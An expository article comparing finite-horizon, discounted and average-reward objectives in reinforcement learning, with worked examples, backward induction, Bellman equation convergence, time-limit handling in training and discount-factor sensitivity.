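# Average-reward, discounted and finite-horizon objectives in reinforcement learning

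## The decision problem and three ways to score it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. After each action it takes in its environment, the agent receives a number, called the reward. Nobody tells it which action would have been best, so it has to find out over many attempts which ways of behaving bring more reward. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) lists games, robotics, power systems and healthcare among the uses, and the fine-tuning of large language models as a more recent one.

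An agent receives rewards one at a time, possibly without end, and can often choose between a little reward soon and a lot later. Comparing two ways of behaving therefore requires a rule that turns the whole stream of rewards into a single score. This rule is called the objective. Most work in the field uses one of three: the total reward up to a deadline (finite-horizon), a total in which later rewards count for less (discounted), or the long-run average reward per step (average-reward).

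### States, actions and policies

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which has four parts. The states describe the situations the agent may be in, such as the position of a self-driving car or the condition of a patient. The actions are what the agent can do in each state, such as turning left or prescribing a drug. The transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state for every state and action. The reward function gives the number the agent receives for taking a given action in a given state. The agent takes one action and receives one reward at each time step.

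A decision process is "Markov", after the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov, if the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the present state and action. Whoever defines the states must therefore include in them anything from the past that affects the future.

Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, give a toy run of such a process. In state 65 the agent takes action 2, receives 7 and lands in state 15. Action 1 then costs it 4 and leads back to state 65. The agent tries action 2 again, and this time it receives 5 and lands in state 44. So the same action in the same state can turn out differently. What stays fixed in their model is the probability of each outcome. (In this run the rewards vary too. Chen and colleagues make the reward a fixed number for each state and action, which is simpler and costs little here, since the three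 objectives depend only on expected rewards.)

A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state. It can name a single action or give probabilities, such as action 2 with probability 0.7 and action 1 otherwise. A policy is stationary if it does not depend on the time, so the agent uses the same action or the same probabilities whenever it returns to a state. Given a policy and a starting state, the model determines the probability of every possible stream of rewards. The expected reward on each step is the average of that step's reward over all the streams, weighted by their probabilities.

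### Tasks that end and tasks that do not

An episodic task, such as a video game, ends and starts over, while a continuing task has no natural end. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, 2025) gives inventory management, content recommendation and portfolio management as examples of continuing tasks. In portfolio management, nobody can return the market to an earlier state so that the agent can try again.

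Episodes can differ in length, and the terms for this are used somewhat inconsistently. *Finite-Sample Analysis of the Monte Carlo Exploring Starts Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses "episodic" only for tasks whose length can vary between attempts, and "finite-horizon" for tasks that always last the same number of steps. Chen and colleagues call fixed-length tasks "episodic" as well. A fixed-length task is easy to rewrite as an episodic one by adding a clock to the state and ending the episode when the clock runs out. The reverse does not work in general, since a game that may go on for any number of moves has no fixed length.

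The difference matters even when the only change is a constant added to every reward. If a robot in a maze receives −1 on every step until it gets out, it does best to leave quickly. If 1 is added to every reward, each step brings 0 and the robot has no reason to hurry. If 2 is added, it does best to stay inside. In a continuing task, the constant is added to every step of every policy, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Wan and colleagues point out that, in general, such a shift changes the problem in an episodic task and is safe only in a continuing one.

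Whether a task is episodic is also partly the designer's decision. Wan and colleagues converted standard episodic benchmarks with simulated running robots into continuing tasks. In most of the episodic versions, a fall ends the episode and the robot loses any reward it could have earned afterwards. In the continuing versions, a fall subtracted 10 points of reward, the robot returned to a starting position, and the run continued. The researchers then scored the policies from both versions on the continuing tasks. The policies trained on those tasks did better, using movements that earned more reward but led to more frequent resets. A robot has more reason to avoid falling when a fall forfeits all future reward than when it subtracts a fixed amount.

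### Why the plain total fails

In an episodic task, the obvious score is the total reward, which is finite as long as episodes end. In a continuing task, the total usually doesn't work as a score. If one agent receives 1 on every step and another receives 2, both totals grow to infinity, so the total gives no grounds for preferring the second agent, even though its rewards are clearly better. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, therefore rule out any comparison between infinite values. Some reward streams have a total that is neither finite nor infinite. If the rewards alternate between +1 and −1, the running total goes 1, 0, 1, 0 and never settles.

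Some endless problems have a finite total even without discounting. In route planning there is normally a goal where a robot can stay at no further cost, so any route that reaches it has a finite total cost. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with the common practice in reinforcement learning of treating the problem as endless and shrinking later rewards so that the sum converges.

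Even a finite total does not guarantee that a best policy exists. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, describes an agent with two actions, a and b. It receives nothing until it first takes b, and then it receives a single reward of (k−1)/k, where k is the step on which it did so. Taking b on step 2 brings 1/2; on step 10 it brings 9/10. With a deadline, the best plan is to wait for the last step. Without one, waiting a step longer always brings slightly more, and an agent that always waits never takes b at all and ends up with nothing. (The reward here depends on the date, so a process with finitely many states cannot reproduce the example exactly.)

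### Three formulas

r₀ is the reward on the first step, r₁ is the reward on the second, and so on. E[…] is the expected value under a given policy from a given starting state.

The total up to a deadline of h steps is

E[r₀ + r₁ + … + rₕ₋₁]

Only rewards before the deadline count, and they count in full. The sum has h terms, so it is finite without any other adjustment.

The discounted total uses a discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1. A reward t steps ahead counts γ to the power t times its size:

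E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …]

The sum has infinitely many terms, but the weights shrink fast enough to keep it finite as long as the rewards are bounded. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on every step adds up to 1/(1−0.9), or 10, and a reward of 2 on every step adds up to 20. The discount factor may represent an interest rate or the chance of surviving another step, or it may only make the sum converge.

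The long-run average per step, which the literature also calls the gain, is

lim (h → ∞) of (1/h) · E[r₀ + r₁ + … + rₕ₋₁]

The average reward is the limit of the total reward up to a deadline, divided by the number of steps, as the deadline goes to infinity. It is 1 and 2 for the two steady streams, and 0 for the stream that alternates between +1 and −1.

These ideas predate reinforcement learning in its present form. Dewanto and Gallagher trace the discounted total to Richard Bellman's work in 1957 and the average to Ronald Howard's in 1960, both in dynamic programming, the mathematics of computing the best policies from a complete model. They also call the discounted total the most popular criterion in reinforcement learning today.

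### The three-branch problem

A small example is enough to set the three objectives against each other. It is a version of one in the survey by Kaelbling and colleagues. The agent makes a single choice, on the first step, between three branches:

- Branch A pays nothing for 2 steps and then 2 per step forever.
- Branch B pays nothing for 5 steps and then 10 per step forever.
- Branch C pays nothing for 6 steps and then 11 per step forever.

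The problem is a Markov decision process with 14 states: the start, 2 along branch A, 5 along B and 6 along C. The last state of each branch leads back to itself and gives a reward on every visit. The agent has a choice only at the start, so choosing a policy means choosing A, B or C. Nothing in the problem is random, so the expected rewards are the actual rewards.

| Branch | Total up to h = 5 | Discounted total, γ = 0.9 | Long-run average |
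|---|---|---|---|
| A | **6** | 16.2 | 2 |
| B | 0 | **59.0** | 10 |
| C | 0 | 58.5 | **11** |

A different branch wins under each objective. With a deadline of 5, branch A gives a reward on three of the five steps, while B and C give none. In the discounted column, a reward of x on every step from t steps ahead onwards is worth x·γᵗ/(1−γ), so A is worth 2 × 0.81/0.1, B is worth 10 × 0.59049/0.1 and C is worth 11 × 0.531441/0.1. In the last column, the initial steps without reward have no effect. Branch C's average after h steps is 11 − 66/h, which is 4.4 at ten steps and 10.34 at a hundred, and approaches 11 as h grows. Its long-run average would still be 11 if the first reward came after a million steps.

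These verdicts depend on the deadline and the discount factor. With deadline h, the total reward is 2(h−2) for A, 10(h−5) for B and 11(h−6) for C, once the branch starts producing reward.

| Deadline h | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | A |
| 5 | 6 | 0 | 0 | A |
| 6 | 8 | 10 | 0 | B |
| 15 | 26 | 100 | 99 | B |
| 16 | 28 | 110 | 110 | B and C tie |
| 17 | 30 | 120 | 121 | C |
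| 1,000 | 1,996 | 9,950 | 10,934 | C |

Branch A has collected 6 by the time B starts to pay. From then on B gains 8 per step on it, so a single payment is enough to put B in front, at a deadline of 6. Between B and C the race is slower. C starts one step later, which leaves it 10 behind, and it then makes up 1 per step. It needs ten payments to draw level, and the tenth comes at a deadline of 16. So A is best for deadlines from 3 to 5, B from 6 to 15, and C from 17 on. (With a deadline of 1 or 2 no branch pays anything and all three tie.)

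The same comparisons decide the discounted case. An agent that chooses C over B gives up a reward of 10 five steps ahead, worth 10γ⁵, and gains 1 extra on every later step, worth γ⁶/(1−γ) in total. These are equal when γ/(1−γ) = 10, which gives γ = 10/11, or about 0.909. A and B are equal when 2γ² = 10γ⁵, which gives γ³ = 1/5, or γ of about 0.585. Branch A is therefore best below 0.585, B between 0.585 and 10/11, and C above 10/11. All three tie only at γ = 0, where only the first reward counts.

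B therefore won only narrowly in the first table. At a discount factor of 0.9, just below the switching point, B beats C by about one per cent, but C is already ahead at 0.91. The average-reward objective has no discount factor to adjust, and it ranks C first.

The two sets of switching points also don't match under the common rule of thumb that a discount factor of γ corresponds to a horizon of about 1/(1−γ) steps, called its effective horizon. A designer with a 12-step deadline who used this rule would choose a discount factor of 11/12, or about 0.917. B wins by 70 to 66 under the deadline, but C wins under that discount factor.

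Kaelbling and colleagues remark in their survey that A becomes best under discounting if the discount factor drops to 0.2, and that B becomes best under the finite-horizon objective if the deadline rises to 1,000. The first remark is right, since A scores 0.1, B 0.004 and C less than 0.001. The second is wrong, because C beats B by 984 at 1,000 steps. B is best for any deadline from 6 to 15. The survey's printed formula runs from r₀ to rₕ, which makes h + 1 rewards instead of h, but C still wins on that count, by 10,945 to 9,960. That count would also change the scores for a deadline of 5 to 8, 10 and 0, whereas the survey gives 6, 0 and 0. The survey is still right that changing the deadline can change the best choice.

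These comparisons all used the same 14 states, paths and payments. Only the objective changed, sometimes by just one step in the horizon or 0.01 in the discount factor, and the best branch changed with it. Fully specifying the environment and rewards therefore does not determine which branch the agent should take.

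## Total reward up to a deadline

The finite-horizon objective includes only the first h rewards. Partway through, the agent cannot change the rewards it has already received, so it should maximise the total over the remaining steps.

Vₖ(s) stands for the largest expected total that the agent can still collect from state s with k steps left. V₀(s) is 0 in every state, because no reward after the deadline counts. For every larger k,

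Vₖ(s) = max over actions a of { r(s, a) + E[Vₖ₋₁(s′)] }

Here r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and s′ is the next state, which may be random.

### Backward induction

The formula gives the values for k steps from the values for k − 1, so a program can compute them one after another, starting at the deadline. This method is called backward induction:

1. With one step left, only the next reward counts. For each state, pick the action with the largest reward, and record the action and the reward.
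2. With two steps left, take each action's reward and add the average of the one-step values over the states it may lead to. Pick the action with the largest sum, and record both again.
3. Carry on in the same way up to h steps.

The result is a table with an action for every state and every number of steps left. Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues state as a theorem in their textbook *Reinforcement Learning: Theory and Algorithms* that no other policy does better, even one that randomises or uses the whole past. The method requires a complete model of the transitions and rewards.

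Consider a machine that is either good or ruined. In the good state, the action "maintain" pays 2 and keeps the machine good, while "harvest" pays 3 and ruins it. A ruined machine pays 0 forever. For the good state, backward induction gives:

| Steps left | Maintain now | Harvest now | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | **3** | harvest |
| 2 | 2 + 3 = **5** | 3 | maintain |
| 3 | 2 + 5 = **7** | 3 | maintain |
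| 10 | 2 + 19 = **21** | 3 | maintain |

With k steps left, the best plan is to maintain until the last step and then harvest, for a total of 2k + 1.

The best action can also depend on the steps left because an agent with fewer steps has fewer chances to try again. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a car stuck in a slow queue, with a reward of 1 for reaching an exit. Staying in the queue moves the car forward one slot with probability 0.5. Overtaking moves it forward with probability 0.8, causes a crash with probability 0.1, and otherwise leaves it in place. One slot from the exit with one step left, the car should overtake, because that gives it a 0.8 chance of reaching the exit instead of 0.5. With two steps left, it should stay in the queue first, which gives a chance of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, compared with 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88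 for overtaking first.

### Why a stationary policy falls short

In both examples the best plan takes different actions in the same state at different times, so it is not stationary. For the machine, the best stationary policy with a deadline of 2 or more always maintains and earns 2h, which is 1 less than the best plan earns. Randomising doesn't help here, because a policy that harvests with a fixed probability on every step may ruin the machine early. The gap can be much larger. If a harvest paid 100 and the deadline were 50, the best plan would earn 198 and the best stationary policy about 129.

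The discounted and average objectives have no last step, and each has an optimal stationary policy here. Under discounting, maintaining forever is worth 2/(1−γ) and harvesting at once is worth 3, so maintaining is better when γ exceeds 1/3. The value of a postponed harvest is a weighted average of these two amounts, so it is never better than both. The long-run average reward is 2 for maintaining forever and 0 for any plan that eventually harvests. The best plan for a deadline of a million steps earns slightly more than 2 per step up to the deadline, but its long-run average is 0 if the machine stays in use afterwards.

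The plans differ only at the very end, which is a common pattern. Mathematicians call results about it turnpike theorems, because a long journey is mostly motorway wherever it starts and finishes. Piunovskiy (2021), in *Turnpikes and Random Walk*, proves one for undiscounted total reward. Suppose that, as the deadline grows, the reward added by one more step approaches the same amount for every starting state. Then there is a number K such that, for any deadline longer than K, the best plan follows average-optimal decision rules on all but the last K steps.

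The machine does not meet this condition, since an extra step adds 2 from the good state and 0 from the ruined one. The pattern still holds, with K = 1. If a ruined machine could be restored by one step of repairs that earns no reward, both the condition and the pattern would hold, and the best plan from the good state would be the same. Piunovskiy warns that the pattern may fail when the condition is not met. K can also be large. In the three-branch problem, the agent is guaranteed to choose the branch with the best average only when the deadline is longer than 16.

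### Using things up before the deadline

The agent harvests on the last step because the objective places no value on the machine's condition at the deadline. The same applies to anything useful only later, such as stock, stored energy or a good reputation. If the agent can turn it into reward before the deadline, the objective favours doing so, however much more it would have been worth afterwards.

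Planners in other fields know this as the end effect. Ikonen describes it in energy systems, where a plan drains the storage by the end of its horizon if the planner puts no value on the leftover energy. *Ending Inventory Valuation in Multiperiod Production Scheduling* describes a similar problem in factories. Managers plan over a much shorter period than they expect the firm to last, because distant forecasts are poor and long plans are hard to compute. Their plans often run the inventory down to zero, which can lead to shortages or excessive setup costs later.

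The inventory paper fixes this by adding a value for whatever is left at the end. In the machine example, suppose a good machine is worth v at the deadline. On the last step, maintaining then brings 2 + v and harvesting brings 3, so any v above 1 prevents the harvest. The designer needs to know only that the machine's future is worth more than 1. In larger problems, a value that gives the right behaviour may be harder to find.

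Harvesting is not always a mistake. If the machine goes to the scrapyard at the deadline, its condition really is worthless by then. Kaelbling and colleagues consider the finite-horizon objective appropriate when the agent's lifetime is known, and point out that often it is not. (They also describe agents whose deadline moves forward with them. Such an agent, always looking two or more steps ahead, would never harvest.)

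### Putting the clock into the state

Adding the number of steps left to the state makes the best plan stationary again. The state "good" becomes, for example, "good, with 7 steps left". The rule "harvest if one step is left, otherwise maintain" then depends only on the state. With a deadline of 100 steps, the machine's two states become 200, plus a final state for when time has run out.

Agarwal and colleagues note that practitioners rarely store a separate policy for every step, since this takes h times as much memory. They usually include the time in the state and represent the policy more compactly with a neural network or similar function. *Learning in Mean Field Games* (2022) points out that for exact computation, it can be simpler to use backward induction without adding time to the state.

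If the agent cannot observe the clock, situations that call for different actions look the same to it. Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with a close relative of the machine. The agent can stay where it is for no reward or jump into a trap, which pays 1 for the jump and then −1 on every later step. The best plan is to jump on the last step. Without a clock, they conclude, the agent can do no better than never jump. (This holds for deadlines of 3 or more. With a deadline of 2, an agent that tosses a coin on each step earns 1/4 on average.)

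Hiding the time from the agent also makes learning unstable, because the end of an episode then looks like a random event whose probability depends on the agent's own behaviour. If the agent stays in its starting state for all T steps, the episode seems to end there with probability 1/T at each step, but if it always leaves at once, the episode never seems to end there.

Pardo and colleagues tested the effect on 19 control tasks, mostly simulated bodies that have to move or balance. They trained agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm, with and without the remaining time as an input. Most tasks had a limit of 1,000 steps. Agents that were given the remaining time did significantly better and learned more stably. At a discount factor of 0.99, agents without it often kept up at first and then levelled off. As they improved, they fell over less and reached the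 time limit more often, so they received different total rewards from states that looked the same to them. With no discounting, their training often broke down completely.

One of the bodies was a one-legged hopper, rewarded for moving forward. When it had a limit of 300 steps and could observe how much time was left, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end, which the researchers call a "photo finish". This is an end effect like the harvest, because staying upright has no value after the last step. If the simulation had continued, the fall would have ended the run.

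Agents without a clock often still perform reasonably well, and the paper gives several possible reasons. The time limit may be so long that they rarely reach it, or the discount factor may be low enough to hide the problem. They may also be able to tell the time from something else, such as the distance they have travelled.

### Deadlines and training time limits

Designers often stop a training simulation after a fixed number of steps, such as 300, even though the task itself continues, so that they can restart the agent somewhere else and expose it to a wider range of situations. A hopper that is supposed to keep going indefinitely should not leap forward just before the cutoff, and showing it the remaining time would encourage that. Pardo and colleagues therefore recommend showing the agent the remaining time only if the deadline belongs to the task. If the limit is only a training device,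 they recommend that the learning algorithm account for the rewards that would have followed.

The correction concerns how the algorithm estimates the value of a state, meaning the discounted total that the agent can expect from there. Many algorithms don't wait for the end of an episode. After each step, they move the estimate for the previous state towards a target, which is the reward just received plus γ times the estimated value of the next state. This use of one estimate to improve another is called bootstrapping. When the task itself ends, nothing follows, so the target is the reward alone. The common mistake is to drop the second term at a time limit as well. The correct rule is:

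- target = r, if the task itself has ended
- target = r + γ · v(s′), otherwise, including at a training time limit

In the machine example with γ = 0.9, maintaining forever is worth 20. Suppose that training restarts every 10 steps and that the agent always maintains. An algorithm that makes the mistake uses a target of 2 + 0.9v on nine steps out of ten, where v is the current estimate, and a target of 2 on the tenth. The average target is 2 + 0.81v, so the estimate settles at about 10.5, the correct value for a discount factor of 0.81. This is still more than the 3 from harvesting, so the agent has no reason to harvest. If harvesting gave a reward of 15, however, the mistaken estimate would lead the agent to harvest even though maintaining is worth more.

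In another experiment, Pardo and colleagues compared three agents on a grid with a reward of 50 in one corner and 20 in the opposite one. Each move gave a reward of −1, staying put gave 0, and episodes lasted at most 3 steps. The agent with a clock went to the nearest goal if it could get there in time and otherwise stayed put. The agent with the corrected targets headed for the more rewarding goal, which is right if the time limit is used only for training. The agent with neither always headed for the nearest goal, even when it had too little time to reach it, which is wrong whether or not the limit is part of the task.

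The correction also worked on larger problems. The hopper trained with it on episodes of 200 steps and then kept hopping for at least a million steps, or about two hours. In a continuing task, an agent had to push a cube to one target after another. The agent trained with the correction for 50 steps at a time, usually enough to reach one target. In tests of 1,000 steps, it reached far more targets than an agent trained without the correction.

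The correction changed the apparent cause of a known problem. Zhang and Sutton had found that learning can suffer when an algorithm stores many past steps and learns from them repeatedly. Pardo and colleagues reproduced this on a grid task with a limit of 200 steps, but once they corrected the targets, the number of stored steps made almost no difference. They suggest that the stored steps had become misleading, because the agent reached the time limit in different places as its behaviour changed.

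Bootstrapping at a time limit works well only if the value estimate it uses is accurate. If every training episode starts from the same state and stops early, the agent may never reach the later states whose values it has to estimate. Pardo and colleagues therefore recommend varying the starting states.

The mistake remained common for years, partly because Gym, a standard toolkit for training environments, used a single signal, "done", for both kinds of ending. According to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, only one of the top four tutorials that Google returned for a popular algorithm in July 2022 handled the difference correctly. Gym 0.26 and its successor, Gymnasium, replaced "done" with "terminated", for an ending that is part of the task, and "truncated", for an interruption from outside it. A deadline that is part of the task counts as termination,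 and the agent then needs to see the remaining time.

The distinction is now standard. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, calls it the most consequential implementation detail in deep reinforcement learning. *rl-triton* (2026), a library for fast training on graphics processors, applies it in its calculations. The library also has to avoid using the next value in memory after an interruption, because that value belongs to a new episode. The algorithm instead needs a separate estimate for the state where the old episode stopped.

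Another remedy is to let episodes run past the nominal limit until the missing rewards hardly matter. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) derives the number of extra steps from the discount factor and the largest possible reward. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, about 460 extra steps keep the error from the missing rewards below 1.

A similar error can distort the evaluation of a finished policy. If the evaluator assumes that a robot that ran out of time would never have succeeded, the policy looks worse than it is. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026), which evaluates policies for robots that handle objects from recorded attempts, reduces this error by using estimated values for the interrupted attempts.

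Even with correct targets, the time limit used in training affects what the agent learns, because it determines what the agent experiences. *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studied tasks in which the agent has to reach a goal as quickly as possible. The researchers counted how often an untrained agent reached the goal by chance within 20,000 steps under different time limits. Limits that produced more of these successes also led to better final performance. The researchers recommend tuning the time limit rather than treating it as part of the task.

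## Discounted reward

Under discounting, a reward three steps ahead is weighted by γ³ no matter how long the agent has been running. The agent therefore faces the same problem each time it returns to a state, so the best action can depend on the state alone. With a finite horizon, the best action in a state can change as time runs out.

### The Bellman equation

v(s) stands for the largest expected discounted total that the agent can obtain from state s. The agent receives one reward now. Everything after that is again a discounted total, but it starts one step later and so counts γ times as much. Therefore

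v(s) = max over actions a of { r(s, a) + γ E[v(s′)] }

This is the Bellman equation. It looks like the formula for backward induction, except that v does not depend on the number of steps left and the same unknown values appear on both sides.

In the machine example with γ = 0.9, the value v of a ruined machine satisfies v = 0.9v, so v = 0. For a good machine, v = max{2 + 0.9v, 3}, so v = 20. Without γ, the second equation would be v = max{2 + v, 3}, which no number satisfies.

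With γ below 1 and finitely many states, the Bellman equation has exactly one solution. The proof also gives a method for finding it, which is to start with any estimates and repeatedly replace them with the values the right-hand side gives for them. Starting from 0, the estimates for the good machine go 3, 4.7, 6.23 and so on towards 20. The errors are 17, 15.3 and 13.77, each 0.9 times the one before.

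The errors shrink in this way in every problem. Take two sets of estimates that differ by at most d in any state:

1. For a given action, the reward is the same under both sets. The average value of the next state differs by at most d, and γ multiplies it, so the action's scores differ by at most γd.
2. This holds for every action, so the best scores also differ by at most γd.
3. One update therefore reduces the largest difference from d to at most γd.

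An update is a contraction if it shrinks the difference between any two value functions to at most γ times its original size, where γ < 1. The update leaves a solution unchanged, so the difference between two solutions would have to be at most γ times itself. This is possible only if the difference is zero, so there cannot be two solutions. Repeated updates converge from any starting point because each change is at most γ times the previous one.

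The lecture notes *Infinite horizon MDPs* (2024) complete the argument by showing that the solution is the best achievable total. After k updates from 0, the estimates equal the best discounted total over k steps, and the amount that later rewards can add shrinks to zero as k grows. Therefore no policy can beat the solution, even if it randomises or uses the whole past, and an agent attains it by taking a maximising action in each state.

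The proof requires no assumption about which states the agent can reach from any other state. It holds both for the machine, which can never recover from ruin, and for tasks in which the agent can always reach every state. Dewanto and Gallagher consider this one of the main advantages of discounting, because average-reward theory must distinguish between such cases.

The contraction also gives a test for when to stop. If one more update would change no estimate by more than δ, every estimate is within δ/(1−γ) of its true value. At γ = 0.99 the error can be as large as 100δ, so estimates that have almost stopped changing may still be far off.

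With infinitely many states, the Bellman equation can have solutions other than the true value function. The notes give an example in which the state is a number s, the next state is always s/γ, and every reward is 0. The true value function, which is 0 everywhere, is the only bounded solution, but v(s) = 5s also satisfies the equation.

### Three readings of the discount factor

The mathematics is the same whether γ describes the designer's preferences, describes a fact about the environment, or is only a setting of the algorithm, all of which can be the case depending on the task.

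The discount factor γ can represent a preference for earlier reward. If money earns interest at a rate ρ per step, a payment of 1 on the next step is worth γ = 1/(1+ρ) now, because that amount would grow to 1 by then. This interpretation fits when the rewards are sums of money or when the people the agent serves prefer to have things sooner.

The value of γ depends on the length of a step. An interest rate of 5% a year gives a γ of about 0.952 with yearly steps and 0.996 with monthly ones. If an engineer doubles the number of decisions a robot makes per second and leaves γ unchanged, the robot's effective horizon in seconds halves.

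**A constant chance that everything stops.** Suppose that all rewards count in full, but that after each step the process stops for good with probability 1 − γ, whatever the agent does. The agent receives the reward t steps ahead only if the process has survived t chances to stop, which has probability γ to the power t. Since stopping does not depend on the states or actions, the expected contribution of that reward is γᵗE[rₜ]. Adding these up gives

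E[total reward before the stop] = E[r₀] + γE[r₁] + γ²E[r₂] + …

The right-hand side is the discounted total, so every policy has the same score under both objectives. In the three-branch problem with γ = 0.9, the process survives until branch B's first reward of 10 with probability 0.59. If it does, it lasts 10 steps on average, including the step with that first reward, and earns 10 at each step. The expected total is 0.59 × 10 × 10 = 59, which matches the discounted total in the earlier table.

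Interpreting the discount factor as the probability of continuing at each step suits interruptions from outside, such as someone switching off a robot. This interpretation also requires the chance of termination to stay constant, so it does not fit an ageing machine that breaks down more often each year. Dewanto and Gallagher warn that it may be inaccurate when termination depends on states or actions.

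The error can be large. For example, a safe action might give a reward of 1 per step with a 1% chance of ending the episode each time, while a risky action gives 2 with a 10% chance. An agent that always chooses the safe action collects a total of 100 on average, compared with 20 for an agent that always chooses the risky one. An objective with one fixed γ and no model of the stopping ranks the risky action first at every value of γ, because its reward per step is higher.

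The remedy is to make stopping part of the environment by adding an end state that each action reaches with its own probability. *Shapley's Stochastic Games* (Kalogiannis, 2021) presents Lloyd Shapley's 1953 model, in which the chance of stopping depends on the state and on both players' moves. If that chance is always at least some positive number p, the update is still a contraction, because it multiplies differences between value estimates by at most 1 − p. In the example, p is 0.01, and the equation v = max{1 + 0.99v, 2 + 0.9v} correctly gives 100. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Discount Factors and Random Horizon* (Ilhuicatzi-Roldán, Cruz-Suárez and Chávez-Rodríguez, 2017) derives a similar equation for a discount factor that can vary with the time, state and action.

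It is tempting to model a task with both fast and slow processes by adding two discounted totals, one with a low γ and one with a high γ. Shwartz (2001), in *Death and Discounting*, shows that such a sum generally describes something else, namely a process with partial information. With equal weights, for instance, it is the objective of an agent that faces one of two stopping rates, each equally likely, and never learns which. (The combined weights no longer shrink by a constant factor, which can lead an agent to abandon its own plans.)

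The discount factor γ is often part of the algorithm and not of the task. For example, a program might receive 1 for winning a game and nothing otherwise, with γ = 0.99. A certain win 100 moves ahead is then worth 0.366, while a gamble with a one-half chance of winning in 20 moves, and otherwise losing, is worth 0.409. The program takes the gamble, although a faster win counts no more under the rules of the game.

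Designers accept such distortions because discounting makes learning easier. It keeps the sum finite and makes the update a contraction. It also reduces noise when an algorithm estimates from experience how to improve a policy, because distant rewards, which vary for many reasons unrelated to the present action, count for less. The price is a systematic error in those estimates. In an experiment by Dewanto and Gallagher with Q-learning, a standard algorithm, higher discount factors slowed learning down, while lower ones led to policies with a worse long-run average. (A low γ can also protect against overfitting when data are scarce.)

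The discounted total is the right score when γ comes from a real interest rate or chance of stopping, and moving γ closer to 1 would then misstate the objective. If γ is only a mathematical convenience, the designer wants something other than the discounted total, so a high discounted score doesn't show that the policy is good.

### How far ahead a discount factor looks

The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is the sum of the weights 1 + γ + γ² + …. Under the stopping interpretation, it is also the average number of rewards the agent receives. Rewards beyond the effective horizon still count toward the discounted return.

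Suppose that no reward exceeds r_max in size. The rewards after the first τ steps can then contribute at most

γ^τ · r_max / (1−γ)

Rewards after the first τ steps contribute at most a fraction γ^τ of the largest possible value, r_max/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99, this fraction is 37% after 100 steps, the effective horizon, and takes 459 steps to fall to 1%.

| Discount factor | Effective horizon | Possible remainder after that many steps | Steps until the remainder is at most 1% |
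|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 35% | 44 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 37% | 459 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 37% | 4,603 |

The last column also gives the number of updates guaranteed to cut any error in the estimates to a hundredth of its initial size. This number grows as the discount factor approaches 1, so planning with a discount factor close to 1 can take many more updates.

In the three-branch problem, C and B have equal value at γ = 10/11, where the effective horizon is 11 steps. With a deadline instead of discounting, C needs 16 steps to match B. At γ = 10/11, the payment of 10 that the agent gives up by choosing C has a discounted value of 6.21. In return, the agent gains five extra payments within the first 11 steps, worth 2.35 in total, and later ones worth 3.86, so most of the gain from C comes after the effective horizon.

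The mismatch is even larger between A and B. Their discounted values are equal at a γ of about 0.585, where the effective horizon is only 2.4 steps, yet B gives no reward for its first 5 steps. B's rewards are five times as large as A's, which makes up for their low weights. When γ is above 0, discounting reduces the weight of distant rewards without excluding them, so a large enough reward can affect the choice from any distance.

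### The range of discount factors splits into intervals

Designers often don't know the exact discount factor to use. To study how much this matters, Smallwood (1966, *Optimum Policy Regions for Markov Processes with Discounting*) developed a procedure for finding the discount factor at which two policies are equally good. He then extended it to map which policy is best across a range of discount factors.

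With finitely many states and actions, the range of γ from 0 up to 1 splits into finitely many intervals, each with a stationary policy that is optimal throughout it. A designer doesn't need the exact value of γ, only the interval that contains it. In the three-branch problem, branch B is optimal for any γ between 0.585 and 0.909.

Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs via the Blackwell Discount Factor*, set out the reason in the course of a longer proof:

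1. For a fixed policy, the Bellman equation has no maximum to take, so it becomes a system of linear equations. Its solution in each state is one polynomial in γ divided by another.
2. The difference between two policies' values has the same form. Unless it is always 0, it equals 0 at only finitely many discount factors.
3. There are only finitely many stationary policies that name a single action in each state, and one of them is optimal at every γ. All their ties together therefore occur at finitely many points, and between neighbouring points the ranking cannot change.

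In *Sensitivity-Analysis in Discounted Markovian Decision Problems*, Hordijk, Dekker and Kallenberg (1985) computed the intervals for Howard's problem about a taxi driver who works in three towns. In their version, the driver can either cruise for passengers or go to a cab stand in each town. Cruising pays more immediately, but going to the cab stand makes the next trip more likely to end in town 2, where fares are highest.

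| Town | Reward for cruising | Reward at the stand | Chance of town 2 next, cruising | Chance of town 2 next, stand | The stand is better above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 15 | 0 | 7/8 | γ = 0.14 |
| 3 | 7 | 4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | γ = 0.52 |
| 1 | 8 | 2.75 | 1/4 | 3/4 | γ = 0.79 |

At γ = 0 the driver cruises everywhere. As γ rises, the driver switches to the cab stand in one town after another, starting where the switch costs least. Of the eight possible policies, four are optimal somewhere. The method starts at γ = 0 and works upwards until it has covered the whole range, whereas Smallwood's handles a fixed range that stops short of 1. (The policy for the last interval, which extends up to 1, matters for the comparison with average reward.)

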